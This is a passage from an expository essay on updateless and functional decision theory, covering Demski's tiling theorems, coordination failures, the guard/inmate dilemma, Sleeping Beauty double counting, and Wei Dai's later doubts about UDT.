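| Times you pay | Wealth if you won the toss | Wealth if you lost it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
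| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under this rule, you pay twice and then stop. Demski presented it as a toy calculation. He admitted that bargaining doesn't explain why you would pay in a single mugging, since the self who loses the toss gets nothing in return. Paying would have to be part of some larger agreement.

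Demski's strongest argument for continuing to learn concerns the choice of prior. Suppose we want to build an AI that follows UDT with humanity's prior, but we have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. A superintelligent AI could find out which is correct. If it stayed updateless about this, it would keep making trade-offs, perhaps disastrous ones, on behalf of the wrong candidate. We would want it to learn which prior is ours before it stopped updating. Demski thought people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) likewise argues that requiring rational agents to be consistent can conflict with learning in extreme cases.

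### Agents that choose one act at a time

Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with their theorem for UDT 1.1, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. No realistic agent could do that calculation. They wanted a result that satisfies the Vingean Principle, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's name for the requirement that an agent be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. So they turned to UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, which uses the prior but chooses a response to one observation at a time.

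UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks you to press a red or a green button, erases your memory of the choice, and asks again, telling you that this is the second time. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If you assign probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). You therefore press red whenever q is above two-thirds, even though pressing green both times pays twice as much as pressing red both times. An agent in this position would want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

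The tiling theorems for UDT 1.0 have to exclude such cases. One of them simply assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good on its own. Demski and his coauthors thought this made the agent's trust in itself rest on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their preferred theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A rewrite changes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't install further rewrites.
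- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Rewriting yourself to do something later is worth the same as pretending to rewrite yourself when you would have done it anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it may not know which acts the theory will recommend.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later act that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair of acts, one now and one later.
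- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects "whichever later act belongs to the best pair" to be worth at least as much as the best pair it can actually name.

The proof compares a rewrite with leaving the code alone. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as a certain pair of acts, which can't be better than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can get at least the value of the best pair by doing its part now and relying on its later self to do the rest. Given Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent knows that its later self will do the rest without being rewritten. So the rewrite can't be strictly better than the best act available without it.

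The agent in this theorem trusts its later self without knowing what it will do. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a demanding assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires an agent that can reason accurately about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a version exists for agents with limited computing power, but they haven't proved one. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto tried to define UDT for such agents using logical induction, but this didn't yield a tiling theorem.

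A commenter under Demski's 2024 post argued that UDT probably doesn't tile. A programmer's decision about what an AI will do may be correlated with the decisions of other humans and other evolved species. If the AI makes the same decision for itself a thousand years later, it may be correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. The programmer would not want the AI to act on correlations that the programmer's own decision lacks, and so would prefer to fix the AI's action now. Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions, and that he regarded this as a difference in how an agent decides, which makes no difference in a fair problem. Fine-Grained Fairness, an assumption he and his coauthors adopted the next year, rules out this difference. The commenter granted that such an assumption would defeat the counterexample, but not that it is usually true in practice.

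### Guards and inmates

The 2017 formula for FDT also selects one act at a time, and an agent that follows it does not endorse it in a simple game. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. As before, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This time, a coin toss makes one player the guard and the other the inmate, and the guard receives 1 extra point whatever happens. Each player learns its own role before choosing.

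The guard's choice is the output of FDT on the input "guard", and the inmate's is the output on "inmate". Neither output depends on the other, so each player treats the other's choice as fixed. If the inmate cooperates with probability p, the guard values cooperating at 2p + 1 and defecting at 2p + 2. Both values are 1 point lower for the inmate. Defecting is worth more in either role, so both players defect. Before learning its role, the agent expects 1.5 points on average, but it would expect 2.5 if both players cooperated. It would give up as much as 1 point to become an agent that cooperates in either role.

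Leaving out the update doesn't help, because the problem comes from comparing single acts. An agent that compares policies values "cooperate in both roles" at 2.5, cooperating in just one role at 2, and "defect in both" at 1.5, so it cooperates and doesn't want to change. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, so the objection applies to the simpler formula they printed, not to the version they prefer. A timeless agent has to both choose policies to do well here and stop updating to do well in counterfactual mugging.

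### What a logical intervention should forget

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to specify the theory well enough to apply it. It starts with how to intervene when the agent has already observed something downstream of its decision, as when the hitchhiker is already in town. It proposes erasing the agent's knowledge of everything downstream, cutting the arrows into the decision node, and then setting the node. The hitchhiker forgets that he has been rescued, values paying at 1,000 − 1 = 999 and refusing at 0, and pays.

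This goes further than the recompute reading of TDT, in which the agent still learns about background conditions from what it sees. In the transparent-box problem with a 1% error rate, that agent could decide to take both boxes if it was already 99% sure that it would. An agent that forgets the box altogether keeps its estimate of the chance of an error at 1%, so it leaves the thousand regardless of what it expected to do.

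Drawing the diagram is still difficult. The essay suggests inferring the arrows from which facts carry information about which others, but an agent that already knows the facts can't do this directly. It would have to return to an earlier state of its beliefs, or use some other measure, such as whether a proof of one fact helps prove the other.

The essay also finds that FDT conflicts with one common form of anthropic reasoning. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, you wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you assign tails a probability of two-thirds when you wake. Suppose that at each waking someone offers you a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. An FDT agent decides for both wakings at once, so it values accepting at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about 33 cents. Before going to sleep, it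 would have valued the same policy at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3, or −50 cents, so it would have bound itself not to bet if it could. The two values differ because the agent, once awake, counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

The essay's remedy is to update only on logical arguments, never on observations. This removes the double counting but draws an awkward line, since an agent may update after multiplying 123 by 456 in its head but not after reading 56,088 from a pocket calculator. The remedy also doesn't cover Nesov's digit of pi. The digit doesn't depend on anything the agent decides, so the intervention doesn't erase it, and an agent that has calculated the digit refuses to pay. Making it pay requires a separate commitment to ignore some of its mathematical knowledge.

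### Dai's doubts about his own theory

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and that nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open. One of them is a race to commit, in which an agent may gain by committing before it works out what others will do. This rewards the agent for thinking less, and Dai saw no clear way to combine it with ignorance about mathematics.

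Another problem is that some agents would not want to become updateless. Suppose that 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and that nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, but without the guard's bonus. The UDT agents cooperate because they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points that way and would get 1 if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points, more than the UDT agents, so they have no wish to become updateless. The UDT agents don't want to switch to CDT either, because each reasons that the other UDT agents would make the same change. Both kinds of agent are therefore stable.

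One reader suggested that the result had nothing to do with decision theory, since any small group that looks after itself can exploit a larger group whose members cooperate. Dai pointed out that the roles aren't interchangeable, because a few timeless agents among many causal ones would do no better than the rest.

Dai also disagreed with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy about priors. Kosoy thought the choice is partly subjective, because each prior suits agents in the kinds of universe to which it assigns high probability, and no prior is best in all of them. Dai said he would find a simply arbitrary answer unsatisfying. In his 2024 exchange with Demski, he described working out what our priors should be as unfinished philosophical work. His November 2025 list of problems he had tried to make clearer to others, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes problems with UDT and the interaction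 between bargaining and uncertainty about mathematics.
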